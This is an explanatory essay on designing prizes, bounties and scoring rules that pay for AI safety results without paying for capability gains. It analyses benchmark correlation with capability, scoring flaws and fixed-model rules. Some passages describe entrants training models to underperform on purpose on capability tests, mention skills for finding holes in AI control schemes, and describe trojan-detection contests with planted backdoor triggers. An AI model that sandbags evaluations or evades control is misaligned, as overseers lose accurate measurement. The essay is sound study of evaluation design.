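# Prizes, bounties and advance commitments that reward AI safety results without rewarding capability

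## How a safety prize can end up paying for capability

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from doing harm, such as trying to make models honest or hard to misuse, or building tools to monitor what they do. Most of the money for this work comes in advance, as grants and salaries. Economists call this push funding because it pays for the attempt. Pull funding, which includes prizes, bounties, advance market commitments and retroactive prizes, pays only when somebody delivers a result. Each of these could in principle buy safety research.

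An AI system often does better on a safety test simply because it has become more capable. A funder who rewards the test score then pays for capability, which companies were going to build anyway, and may get no new safety method.

### Ways of paying for a result

The forms of payment differ in who loses if the work fails, when the funder pays, and how much the funder has to decide before anyone starts.

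| Form | What the funder pays for | Who bears the risk of failure | When money moves | What the funder must settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant (push funding, for comparison) | A planned piece of work | The funder | Before or during the work | The topic, the recipient, or both |
| Prize | The best entry, or any entry that meets a stated bar | The entrants | After judging | The bar, or a way of ranking entries |
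| Bounty | Each verified instance of something, such as a flaw in a system | The people searching | After each verification | What counts as an instance, and its price |
| Advance market commitment (AMC) | Purchases of a product that does not yet exist | The developers | As buyers take delivery | The product's specification and the terms of purchase |
| Retroactive prize | Finished work that proved useful | The researchers | After the work has shown its value | Who will judge |

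Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, distinguish absolute prizes from relative ones. The Ansari XPRIZE was an absolute prize of $10 million for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach 100 kilometres twice in two weeks. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a relative prize when it offered $2 million for the fastest driverless vehicle over a desert course. A relative prize is easier to write because the organiser needs only a way to compare entries. In both kinds the entrants bear the losses, which Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026) counts among the attractions for a funder, who pays only for final success.

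Bounties are most familiar from computer security. Google pays outside researchers for flaws they find in its products, and in July 2024 it raised its rewards by up to 200% for the most serious class. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) found that the increase redirected veteran researchers' attention and brought top newcomers into the programme.

The best-known advance market commitment (AMC) set aside $1.5 billion to subsidise future purchases of pneumococcal vaccines. Funders have since made similar commitments outside medicine. The Center for Global Development's *How Big Should a Pull Incentive Be* lists recent cases that include carbon removal and, in Britain, AI hardware.

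Retroactive prizes require the least from the funder at the start. Owocki (2026), in *Retroactive Funding*, traces the case for them to a 2021 argument by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, that people can agree on what was useful more easily than they can predict what will be. But researchers have no stated standard to meet and no income until the judges review their work, and Owocki lists the quality of evaluation and the timing of payment among the unsolved problems.

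### Why a funder would choose them

A grant-maker has to guess who will succeed, while applicants usually know more about their own abilities but can't easily prove it. With a prize, the funder doesn't have to guess, because people who rate their own chances highly will enter and the results will show who was right. OscarD (2026) argues in *AI safety prizes* that this works well when nobody can predict the winner but anybody competent can verify the solution. Mathematical proofs suit prizes because they take far less work to check than to find, but policy ideas suit them badly because they can be harder to judge than to come up with. OscarD adds that donors with fast-growing investments also have a financial reason to use prizes, since money that stays invested until a result arrives could easily buy twice as much.

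Prize entrants have to finance their own work, and Clancy and colleagues point out that a prize can lower the overall chance of success if it shuts out capable teams that have no savings. Competitors also have a reason to hide early results from one another.

AI safety meets the condition about unpredictable winners better than the condition about verification. Clancy and colleagues use it as their example of a problem that a policymaker can name without being able to describe a solution, because nobody can yet say what a verifiably safe system would look like or how to test for one. In their framework, a relative prize suits a funder who is in that position and also cannot pick out the best researchers. OscarD is hopeful about hardware for verifying how data centres use their chips, where engineers can write a detailed specification, but pessimistic about writing one for alignment, the problem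 of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

How the organiser ranks the entries matters a good deal. A vague criterion may keep serious teams away, since the funder could always decide that they fell short. But if the criterion is precise, entrants will raise their scores however they can, and on many safety measures, using a more capable model is a reliable way to do that.

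### The most truthful chatbot

Suppose a foundation offers a million dollars for the most truthful chatbot and measures truthfulness by counting wrong answers to a long list of questions. One team trains its model to report what it has learned even when the user wants to hear something else. (The Alignment Research Center's eliciting latent knowledge prize also aimed to get models to report what they know.) Another team enters a bigger model trained on more text, which wins because it knows more facts and makes fewer mistakes. The winning model may still flatter and mislead users as readily as a smaller one, because the contest didn't test for that.

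*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) distinguishes three ways a model can become more truthful, and the distinction explains the result. The model can become more accurate, better calibrated (its stated confidence matches how often it is right), or more honest. Accuracy is part of what the paper calls general capability, which is how well a model answers, reasons and makes decisions across typical tasks. The paper therefore advises researchers who want a clear safety gain to work on calibration and honesty.

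The chatbot contest is invented, but the same confusion occurs with real tests. Researchers often study truthfulness and deception using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around popular misconceptions. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on TruthfulQA followed general capability so closely across the chat models it compared that it calls performance on the test a rebranding of accuracy.

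The foundation wanted differential safety progress, meaning an improvement in safety beyond what a rise in general capability would have brought. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate it with anomaly detection, the ability to notice inputs unlike anything in the training data. When they plot image models by accuracy and anomaly detection, the more accurate models tend to be better detectors. A method makes differential progress when it lifts a model above this trend, rather than just moving it further along.

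Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a capability gain as a safety gain, and they note that this can happen without any intent to deceive. Grants have this problem too, since researchers have a reason to describe capability work in whatever terms a safety funder likes. But a grant officer can reject a proposal. A prize organiser who has announced a scoring rule has much less room to refuse the top-scoring entry, even when everyone can see that its score comes from a capability gain.

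### Three routes, and rules that close only one

The bigger chatbot won because the team entered a stronger model, with no new safety method. The foundation could have gotten the same improvement for free by waiting a year.

A prize can also reward capability when entrants use AI as a research tool to prepare their entries. An entrant with a stronger AI can use it to generate ideas, run experiments or search for flaws, and so beat rivals with weaker assistants. The funder still gets a real result, but the money rewards access to the best AI systems, and some of the work might have become cheap for anyone to do once those systems spread.

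In the spillover route, a real safety result also makes AI systems more capable. The funder gets the result it asked for, along with a capability gain it did not want. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such side effects capabilities externalities.

An organiser who blocks one of these routes may wrongly believe the problem is solved. The obvious repair to the truthfulness contest is a fixed-model rule, under which the organiser supplies one model and every entry has to work on it. This stops the bigger chatbot from winning, but an entrant could still submit only an instruction telling the model to think step by step before it answers. The entry would win by reducing wrong answers, yet the same instruction also helps with mathematics and planning. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses this technique as a warning. It looked like a harmless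 way to get more careful reflection from a model, but it later inspired the training methods behind today's reasoning models.

The essay's other example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the answers that people prefer. Researchers adopted it to make models behave as intended, but it also made them more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika's explanation is that users prefer smarter models.

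Suppose the organiser instead tries to prevent spillover by disqualifying any method that raises a model's scores on general tests. If teams may still bring their own models, one can pick the strongest available and apply a method that does almost nothing. The entry passes the check because the method hasn't raised the model's scores, and it wins because the model was already strong, so the prize still rewards entering a more capable model.

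A bounty for flaws in one particular system blocks that route completely, because nobody submits a model, and a list of flaws in one product does little for AI in general. It does not block the research-tool route. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026), AI has made it cheaper to produce candidate security flaws, which gives the companies that run bounties a reason to separate reports that save them real repair work from reports that only give them more to review. Google has already changed its rewards for flaws in Android and Chrome to favour the kinds of report it finds most valuable. That protects Google from paying for useless reports, but the researcher with the strongest AI can still collect most of the rewards. This may not matter to a company that wants secure software, but it might matter a good deal more to a funder hoping to build up a field of safety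 researchers.

A ban on AI assistance would not stop a safety prize from paying for capability either. Even if an organiser could enforce the ban, a person working without AI can think of a training method that makes every model more capable.

### Should funders insist on separating the two?

The wish to pay only for safety reflects a more general idea about technology. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) propose that governments and funders try to influence the order in which technologies arrive. They would delay or halt some technologies that raise a risk, and bring forward others that defend against the risk, make the risky technology safer or replace it. Sandbrink and colleagues cite efforts to advance low-emission technologies first to limit climate change as a precedent, and credit the concept to Nick Bostrom. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive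 innovation* (2024), keeps the argument under a new name. The approach depends on foreseeing what a technology will do and changing when it arrives, and they judge both to be "sometimes viable". A prize can help with timing, but it doesn't help the funder foresee which safety results will also advance capability.

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that AI safety researchers should, at a minimum, measure how their method affects general capability and show that it improves the balance between safety and capability. More cautious researchers should aim for no effect on capability. Some researchers object that they can't study certain safety problems without more capable systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many important problems don't require such systems, that advancing capability is "obviously not neglected", and that safety researchers can use stronger models once the rest of the field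 builds them.

A safety prize that ends up paying for capability can waste the funder's money. Clancy and colleagues observe that public money may be unnecessary where commercial returns already attract enough private capital, and few goals attract more of it than capable AI. Such a prize can also do harm. Ren and colleagues found that more generally capable models contain more knowledge that would help someone build weapons, so a model that becomes more truthful by growing larger has not necessarily become less dangerous.

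The leading AI companies have argued that safety research is tied to capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that treating the two separately is "a false dichotomy", and Anthropic said that year that it exists largely because safety research has to be done on frontier systems, the most capable of their day. Both companies sell such systems, and critics call the argument an excuse. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* tested the argument by having a language model grade how far the central result of each of 521 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025 depended on frontier capability. Of the 477 works that received a grade, 2.7% needed frontier capability. In another 32.9%, stronger models materially improved the work but weren't essential. These figures are strong evidence against the claim that safety research generally has to happen at the frontier.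 They provide little evidence about spillover, because they measure how much safety research relies on capability rather than how much it advances capability.

A comment on *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* offers a better defence of safety work that also advances capability. The essay opposes efforts to improve AI at skills that alignment research needs, such as philosophical reasoning, because general AI development needs many of the same skills. The commenter, who works on such efforts, replies that most alignment projects have side effects, which a funder has to weigh against the benefit. The commenter also argues that companies already push so hard on general capability that a small contribution from outside barely changes the pace.

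Hendrycks and Mazeika also start from the fact that capability is already well funded, but they use it to argue that nobody should fund capability in the name of safety. The two conclusions are more compatible than the dispute suggests. If capability is already well funded, buying more of it on purpose is a poor use of money, but a little is tolerable as a by-product of something valuable. Even Altman writes that safety progress should rise relative to capability progress, which comes close to Hendrycks and Mazeika's minimum. On this reasoning, a funder could knowingly pay for a safety method that modestly advances capability, but would have no reason to pay for a model that is bigger but otherwise not new.

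The commenter also describes a case where tolerance would be a mistake. Some skills, such as finding holes in schemes meant to keep AI systems under control, would help an AI system seize power but are far from anything companies are trying to train. Hardly anyone else is working to improve these skills, so safety work that did improve them could make a large difference, and an organiser who checked only for a rise in general test scores could easily miss the improvement.

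## Testing whether a safety score merely tracks general capability

The foundation that offered a million dollars for the most truthful chatbot could have seen its mistake in advance by putting its questions to a few dozen existing models and checking whether the more capable ones did better. Ren and colleagues made this check a standard calculation and applied it to dozens of safety benchmarks (sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers). Their "capabilities correlation" is the rank correlation, across many models, between a safety score and a general capability score. A funder can compute it for any metric before promising money.

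### How the calculation works

The method starts with a table that has one row for each model and one column for each test of general capability. Ren and colleagues filled it with scores from 26 chat models, which developers have trained to follow instructions and hold conversations, on 12 tests. The tests include school mathematics, medical exam questions, common sense and broad academic knowledge. The researchers separately analysed 27 base models, which have not had the conversational training.

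Raw scores on different tests aren't comparable, since 60% may be excellent on one and poor on another. The next step is therefore to standardise each column by subtracting its average from every score and dividing the result by the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the average. Every column then has an average of 0 and a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 1. A standardised score of +1 means that a model scored one standard deviation above the average for that test.

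The 12 columns then have to become one number per model. A plain average would do, but Ren and colleagues used principal component analysis, which chooses a weight for each test. Among all sets of weights whose squares add up to 1, it picks the set that spreads the models' weighted totals as widely as possible. That set is the first principal component. Since every column has the same variance, the widest spread comes from giving most weight to tests on which the same models tend to do well. If z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's standardised scores and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights, then

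capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Among the chat models, this score ran from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B down to −7.56 for the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B. The scores are relative to the other models in the table. The first component, which gives each model its single score, held 70.8% of the variance across the 12 tests. The rest includes cases where a model is unusually good or bad at one kind of task. Ren and colleagues also compared the score with the amount of computing used to train each model. For base models the correlation was 96.5%, even though the score uses only test results.

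The last step brings in safety. Ren and colleagues ran each safety benchmark on the same models, flipped the scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer, and computed Spearman's rank correlation with the capability score. This statistic ignores the size of the scores and compares only the order in which they put the models. If no two models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

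where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take five models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them are one place off, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give something near 0. Ren and colleagues write 0.8 as 80%, though it isn't a percentage of anything.

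The paper offers two comparisons for judging whether a correlation is high. Scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same skills, correlate at 81.5%. Pairs of capability tests in the chat-model table correlated at 67.5% on average. The paper treats anything below 40% as low, which is only a convention, though a reasonable one.

### The 2024 results

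About half the benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to capability. This selection shows the range among chat models.

| Benchmark | What earns a model a high score | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Reasoning correctly about sentences chosen to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
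| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Holding conversations that a judge model rates highly | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| RuLES (red-team part) | Keeping to a rule while a user tries to get around it | 16.1% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing harmful requests that come with tricks to bypass safeguards | −28.4%, −31.4%, −42.8% |
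| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer back | −66.8% |
| WMDP (chemistry, cybersecurity, biology) | Lacking knowledge that would help someone build weapons or attack computers | −81.1%, −86.0%, −87.5% |

A prize for the best score on any of the first five could easily have gone to a bigger model. TruthfulQA tracked the capability score almost as closely as MMLU did (83.2%), and MMLU is one of the 12 tests that make up that score. QuALITY is perhaps the most awkward case, because researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but when it is used to rank models, it measures reading comprehension.

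A benchmark's subject didn't reliably predict how closely its scores tracked general capability. ANLI and the jailbreak tests both cover adversarial robustness, and ETHICS and the sycophancy test both cover machine ethics, yet results differed within each field. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability more closely than tests of how a model tends to behave, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

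How a benchmark is scored can affect its correlation with general capability as much as what it tests. When chat models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA's questions, the correlation was 32.8% if the answers were scored only for truthfulness and 72.9% if they were also scored for informativeness. A model can do well on truthfulness alone by declining to comment.

A safety test whose scores have a strongly negative correlation with capability also needs a usefulness floor, meaning a minimum score on ordinary tasks. Ren and colleagues conclude that tests of hazardous knowledge are not prone to safetywashing, since a company can't raise its score by building a more capable model. But contestants can enter a less capable one. A very weak model would do well on a test that rewards ignorance of weapons, and would also have an advantage on tests of sycophancy.

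All these figures come from open models such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, which are far weaker than today's. Newer work also finds that some safety scores follow capability and others don't. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models turn to dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was near the top of those ratings and among the models most prone to dangerous behaviour, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, was much less prone to it. However, LMArena ratings are a rougher measure of capability than the 2024 score from Ren and colleagues, who found that an earlier version of the ratings correlated with their score at 62.1%.

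Newer evidence supports the older warning in the case of bias. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlates more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In 2024, Ren and colleagues measured a correlation with general capability of 76.8% for BBQ questions that contain enough information to answer them, and −37.3% for the ambiguous ones. Companies releasing new models often report BBQ accuracy and no other measure of bias.

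### Does the correlation describe the test or the models?

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarised the work on LessWrong, where a reader called shash42 made what is probably the strongest objection to it. A capabilities correlation may reflect how developers happened to train their models more than any property of the benchmark. Newer models tend to be more capable. If their developers also put more work into safety, the two scores would rise together even if capability did nothing for safety.

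The negative correlations also depend on which models are tested. If developers begin removing hazardous knowledge from their strongest models, the correlation for weapons tests could turn positive even if the questions stayed the same. Someone who wanted a low correlation for a favourite benchmark could get one by filling the panel with models that have had extra safety training.

The co-author adamk conceded most of this, agreeing that the correlation does not show a causal or intrinsic link, depends on which models and capability tests are included, and may not hold for later models. In adamk's view, the method makes most sense among models trained with the same mix of techniques. The post itself notes that TruthfulQA had appeared less correlated with scale among weaker models, and predicts a similar change for sycophancy. But adamk still defends a more modest use of the correlation, as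 a starting point for asking which safety problems will persist as models grow.

The objection seriously weakens the claim that a benchmark "measures capabilities". It matters less to a prize organiser, who has the narrower worry that somebody could win by entering a stronger model with no new safety method. Even if recent models score higher only because their developers trained them more carefully, an entrant can still win with the latest one, and the funder still gets nothing new. But the objection does mean that the figure can go out of date, because contests often run for months and the models released in that time may not follow the old pattern.

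Another reader, nostalgebraist, noted that a correlation leaves out how much the scores vary. If the weakest and strongest models are two points apart on a test, capability might explain their order perfectly, but a safety method that added twenty points would still win. If the same models were fifty points apart, nobody would notice the method. The co-author agreed that the variation in scores is the more natural thing to look at here. An organiser should therefore compare how much an entrant gains from switching to a stronger model with how much it gains from using the best known safety method.

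A high correlation also doesn't make a property unimportant. The correlation only covers what the benchmark tests, and adamk and colleagues acknowledge that a highly correlated benchmark may have failed to capture the property it was built for. Ren and colleagues want safety researchers to concentrate on problems that bigger models won't solve, and a funder who takes that view might drop truthfulness altogether. The foundation may well still want to pay for honesty, but it needs a different metric or a rule about which models people can enter.

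### How many models are enough?

A correlation calculated from a few models is unreliable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents, systems that act through software tools. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each was unsafe. Specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly clears, had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU among the first nine models but 0.16 among 20. An organiser who tested only the first nine would have rejected specificity as a metric because it seemed to track capability.

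They saw something similar with two safety scores. Specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

Eighteen models is also a small sample. They estimate that a panel of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.62, and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one. Models from the same developer also tend to be similar, so a panel provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. Leaving out one developer at a time changed the correlation from 0.02 to values between −0.22 and 0.39.

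The 2024 panel was only slightly larger, at 26 models. If those models were independent, a measured correlation of 40% would have a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 70%, by a standard approximation. The true uncertainty is wider, because eight of the 26 were versions of Qwen 1.5. Correlations above 80% are fairly secure, since the same approximation puts the lower end of their intervals above about 60%. But benchmarks at 33% and 45% could easily switch order on a new set of models, so the 40% threshold can't reliably separate them.

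The correlation between a safety score and capability may change when more models are tested. Wang and colleagues tested whether models avoid blackmail and leaking secrets in staged scenarios. Among the first 21 models, the more capable ones tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.44. When newer models were added, for a total of 40, the correlation was −0.16. The uncertainty range for that change includes zero, so it's unclear whether the newer models really differ or the first 21 were unrepresentative by chance.

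### Scores that reward something else

A low correlation means only that something other than general capability determines the models' ranking. A benchmark that scored models at random would pass the test, as would one that rewarded a useless habit.

R-Judge's official score comes close to doing that. It is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Consider a program that answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1, and its precision is simply the share of records that are unsafe, π. Its score is therefore

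F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and the program scores 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that this score beat five of the 21 real models with valid results, all of which had some ability to tell unsafe records from harmless ones. OpenAI's o3-mini, which cleared 97% of the harmless records, scored 0.702, barely above the program's score.

An organiser who simply picked the metric least correlated with general capability would have chosen the one that is easiest to cheat. Specificity correlated with MMLU at only 0.16, but a program that always answered "safe" would get a perfect score on it. The same program would score only 0.5, no better than guessing, on balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's success rates on safe and unsafe records. But balanced accuracy correlated with MMLU at 0.71.

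A model can score well on a benchmark of harmful requests by habitually refusing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, using a method from educational testing. The method treats a model like an exam candidate with an underlying ability θ. Each test item has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the item separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. The probability of a safe answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). They estimated a separate ability for each of eight safety benchmarks, then used the 134 models with complete results to look for a smaller number of factors that could explain the eight abilities.

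Three factors explained 77% of the variation between models: strictness of refusal, truthfulness, and a third labelled contextual harm. A single safety factor explained only 47%. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests, ranked models similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. Both had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, which gives credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses more of everything scores higher on the first two and lower on the third. If a contest averages its scores and has more tests of harmful requests than of harmless ones, a model that refuses indiscriminately can win. Checking whether the scores correlate with capability wouldn't necessarily reveal this problem.

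The evidence for a refusal factor is stronger than the evidence that there are three factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't clearly decide between two factors and three. The contextual harm factor is based on two benchmarks, the only two of the eight scored by string matching, so part of that factor may come from the scoring method.

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) also tested the influence of scoring methods, by running every combination of prompts and scorers from five benchmarks on 13 models. Changing the scorer typically moved a model's rate of unsafe answers more than changing the prompts did, though they call this result suggestive because the panel of models was small. One benchmark's scorer marked 97% of the answers to its own prompts unsafe, while another benchmark's scorer marked about 12% of the same answers unsafe.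 The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places in the ranking, but models in the middle moved, and one model fine-tuned for finance shifted across nine of the 13 positions. The choice of scorer could therefore decide which of two close contest entries wins the money.

Some benchmarks have also become so easy that they barely distinguish between most models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on a well-known set of hostile dialogues from Anthropic. The order of those 67 models, and therefore most of any rank correlation, depends on the few items they still fail. Item response theory can recover some differences among them, but a prize based on the raw score would reward very small margins.

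The field as a whole has similar problems. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81% test only for known risks defined in advance, 79% rely on pass-or-fail rates, and 68% use a single exchange with the model, although people often use AI in longer interactions. Only 38% ground their definitions in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Fixed data, which 89% use, is a particular weakness in a contest because entrants who have seen the questions can train on them.

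Yu and colleagues describe the problem as a proxy of a proxy. Researchers turn an idea such as harmlessness into a set of prompts, then turn the answers into a number, and each step can lose what the funder cared about. Halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm to users. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often rank models quite differently. They point out that researchers may mean different things by "bias" or "refusal", so the disagreement doesn't prove that any of the tests is badly made. But a funder who wants a less biased model still has to decide which meaning to pay for.

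### A check to run before announcing a metric

An organiser can test a proposed metric before any money is at stake, and the test needn't be expensive. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen items per model could stand in for several full benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost.

1. Fix the whole metric first, including the scorer and its instructions. Run it on as many models as possible from many developers, covering the range that entrants could use and including the newest. Forty models would be much better than ten, though still too few to settle a borderline case.

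2. Submit some deliberately worthless entries: a program that refuses everything, one that gives the same verdict every time, one that declines to comment, and the smallest model available. If any of them beats a serious model, the metric needs repair.

3. Measure general capability on the same models under identical conditions, and compute the correlation. Then repeat the calculation with each developer left out in turn, and again within groups of models that had similar training. If the answer changes a lot, the panel is too small to rely on.

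4. Compare the points an entrant would gain by switching from a middling model to the strongest one available with the points that the best known safety method adds to a single model. This comparison tells the organiser more than any cut-off such as 40%.

5. Rescore the same answers with a second scorer and see whether the leading models change places.

6. Run the check again before the deadline, using models released since the announcement. The contest rules should state in advance what will happen if the result has changed.

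If using a stronger model raises the score more than a good safety method does, the organiser shouldn't let entrants bring their own models under that metric. If weaker models score better, the contest needs a minimum standard of usefulness. A correlation near zero suggests only that entrants wouldn't gain an advantage by bringing a more capable model. The calculation can't detect spillover or an advantage from stronger research tools.

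## Scoring rules that hold capability constant

An organiser can still use a metric that tracks capability. One option is to let entrants bring any model and subtract an estimate of how much its capability added to the score. Another is to give every team the same model. Subtraction looks easier because entrants can choose their own models, but it gives them a reason to make those models look less capable than they are.

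### What a correction pays for

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which a worker divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure some of them better than others. Paying for the tasks that are easier to measure draws effort away from the rest. In one of their examples, teachers paid according to test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

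A prize entrant faces a similar choice. Suppose a team puts effort s into safety and effort c into making its model more capable, and the contest score is

score = s + βc

Here β is the number of points that one unit of capability effort adds. If each point is worth w to the team, a unit of safety effort earns w and a unit of capability effort earns wβ. An organiser who estimates β as β̂, and subtracts β̂c from the score, changes the reward to

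reward = w[s + (β − β̂)c]

When the estimate β̂ is too low, β − β̂ is positive and the prize still rewards capability. When it is too high, the difference is negative, and the team does better with a model that is less capable or looks it.

How much harm a leftover reward does depends on whether the two kinds of work compete for the same people and machines. Let the team's costs be ½s² + ½c² + γsc, where γ runs from 0 (no competition) towards 1, and write k for β − β̂. If k is larger than γ, the team does best by choosing

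s = w(1 − γk) / (1 − γ²) and c = w(k − γ) / (1 − γ²)

If k is at or below γ, capability work isn't worth the effort, so the team does none and sets s equal to w. With w = 1, γ = 0.5, β = 0.8 and no correction, the team chooses s = 0.8 and c = 0.4. If the organiser subtracts only 0.3c, k falls to 0.5, and the team cuts capability effort to zero and raises safety effort to 1. A rough correction could be good enough, provided the organiser can observe c.

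In practice the organiser sees only the model's results on a capability test. Suppose the team hides h units of capability by getting the model to fail questions it could answer, while leaving its safety score alone. The organiser then subtracts β̂(c − h), and the reward becomes

reward = w[s + (β − β̂)c + β̂h]

Hiding earns the team β̂ per unit even when the organiser's estimate is exactly right, and a stronger correction pays more for it.

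### Scoring entries against the trend

A hypothetical contest shows the appeal of correcting for capability and the problem with it. The organiser has tested many existing models and found that their safety scores, S, follow the line S = 40 + 0.5C, where C is a general capability score. The prize goes to the entry whose safety score is furthest above the line.

| Entry | Capability reading (C) | Safety score (S) | Trend at that reading | Margin |
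|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 86 | 85 | 1 |
| B | 60 | 78 | 70 | 8 |
| B, underperforming on purpose | 40 | 78 | 60 | 18 |
| A, underperforming on purpose | 40 | 86 | 60 | 26 |

Entry A wins on the raw score, but nearly all of its lead comes from being a stronger model. Entry B wins on the adjusted score, which is what the funder wants. The organiser doesn't need a very accurate slope to rank them correctly, because B stays ahead at any slope above 8/30, or about 0.27. But slope estimates from a few dozen models can vary a lot, so a closer pair of entries could easily swap places.

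If B's team trains its model to fail some of the capability questions, lowering its C to 40, its margin rises from 8 to 18 with no gain in safety. A's team can do the same and raise its margin to 26. Once every team has lowered its C to the same level, the organiser subtracts the same amount from every team's score, and the most capable model wins again.

The organiser could try to use a capability measure that entrants don't control. For a well-known model, scores published before the contest would work. The organiser could also use training compute, which Ren and colleagues found correlates closely with the capability score, but a team that trained its own model could understate how much it used. Another option is to mix the capability questions in with the safety questions so that a model can't easily treat them differently. None of these is secure enough to justify a large payment. The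 adjusted score seems better suited to comparing public models whose developers had no reason to game it.

### Supplying the model

Under a fixed-model rule the organiser chooses a model M and scores each entry by what it adds:

gain = S(method applied to M) − S(M)

Since S(M) is the same for everyone, subtracting it doesn't change the ranking, but it matters when the payment depends on the size of the gain or when the organiser averages over several models. The rule completely prevents entrants from winning by entering a more capable model, and nobody profits from hiding M's capability because the organiser already knows it.

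Entrants can still add capability through the method itself. A team could train M on answers from a much stronger model, or have M consult one while it works, and either would make M better at many things besides safety. So the organiser has to specify what a method may contain. It should also run general tests on M before and after applying the method to measure C(method applied to M) − C(M). A large rise is a sign of spillover, as with the instruction to think step by step.

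The baseline is easy to get wrong, because a model's score depends on the software around it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 did far better on a set of puzzle games once the software let it retain its earlier reasoning and compress its history. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a similar gap for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the same benchmark in the standard set-up and 100% with an adapter that carried its reasoning from one move to the next. Both are capability results, but a safety baseline could be just as sensitive. If the organiser runs M with poor settings, an entrant can win the prize by fixing them. A sensible organiser would spend some time improving S(M) by ordinary means and publish the set-up before opening the contest.

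### Contests to find planted trojans

The organisers of several safety contests have supplied the model, and many of these contests concern trojans, also called backdoors. A trojan is a behaviour planted in a model that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. Trojans suit a fixed-model rule well because the organiser plants them and so knows the right answers, and because owning a better model doesn't change an entrant's task.

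The Trojan Detection Challenge (2023), held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, offered a $30,000 reward. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules. The organisers supplied two language models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and ran a separate contest on each. Each model contained 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target outputs. Entrants received all the outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80 without changing the model's weights.

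The organisers also cut the limit on computing power to the equivalent of two days on a single A100, a data-centre chip, for the smaller model and four days for the larger one (Mazeika, *TDC 2023 Update*, 2023). They said this was to make better algorithms count for more. Entrants could submit five times a day during the development phase, but the leaderboard for that phase didn't decide the ranking. The final test used new triggers and targets (Trojan Detection Challenge, *TDC 2023 Update*, 2023).

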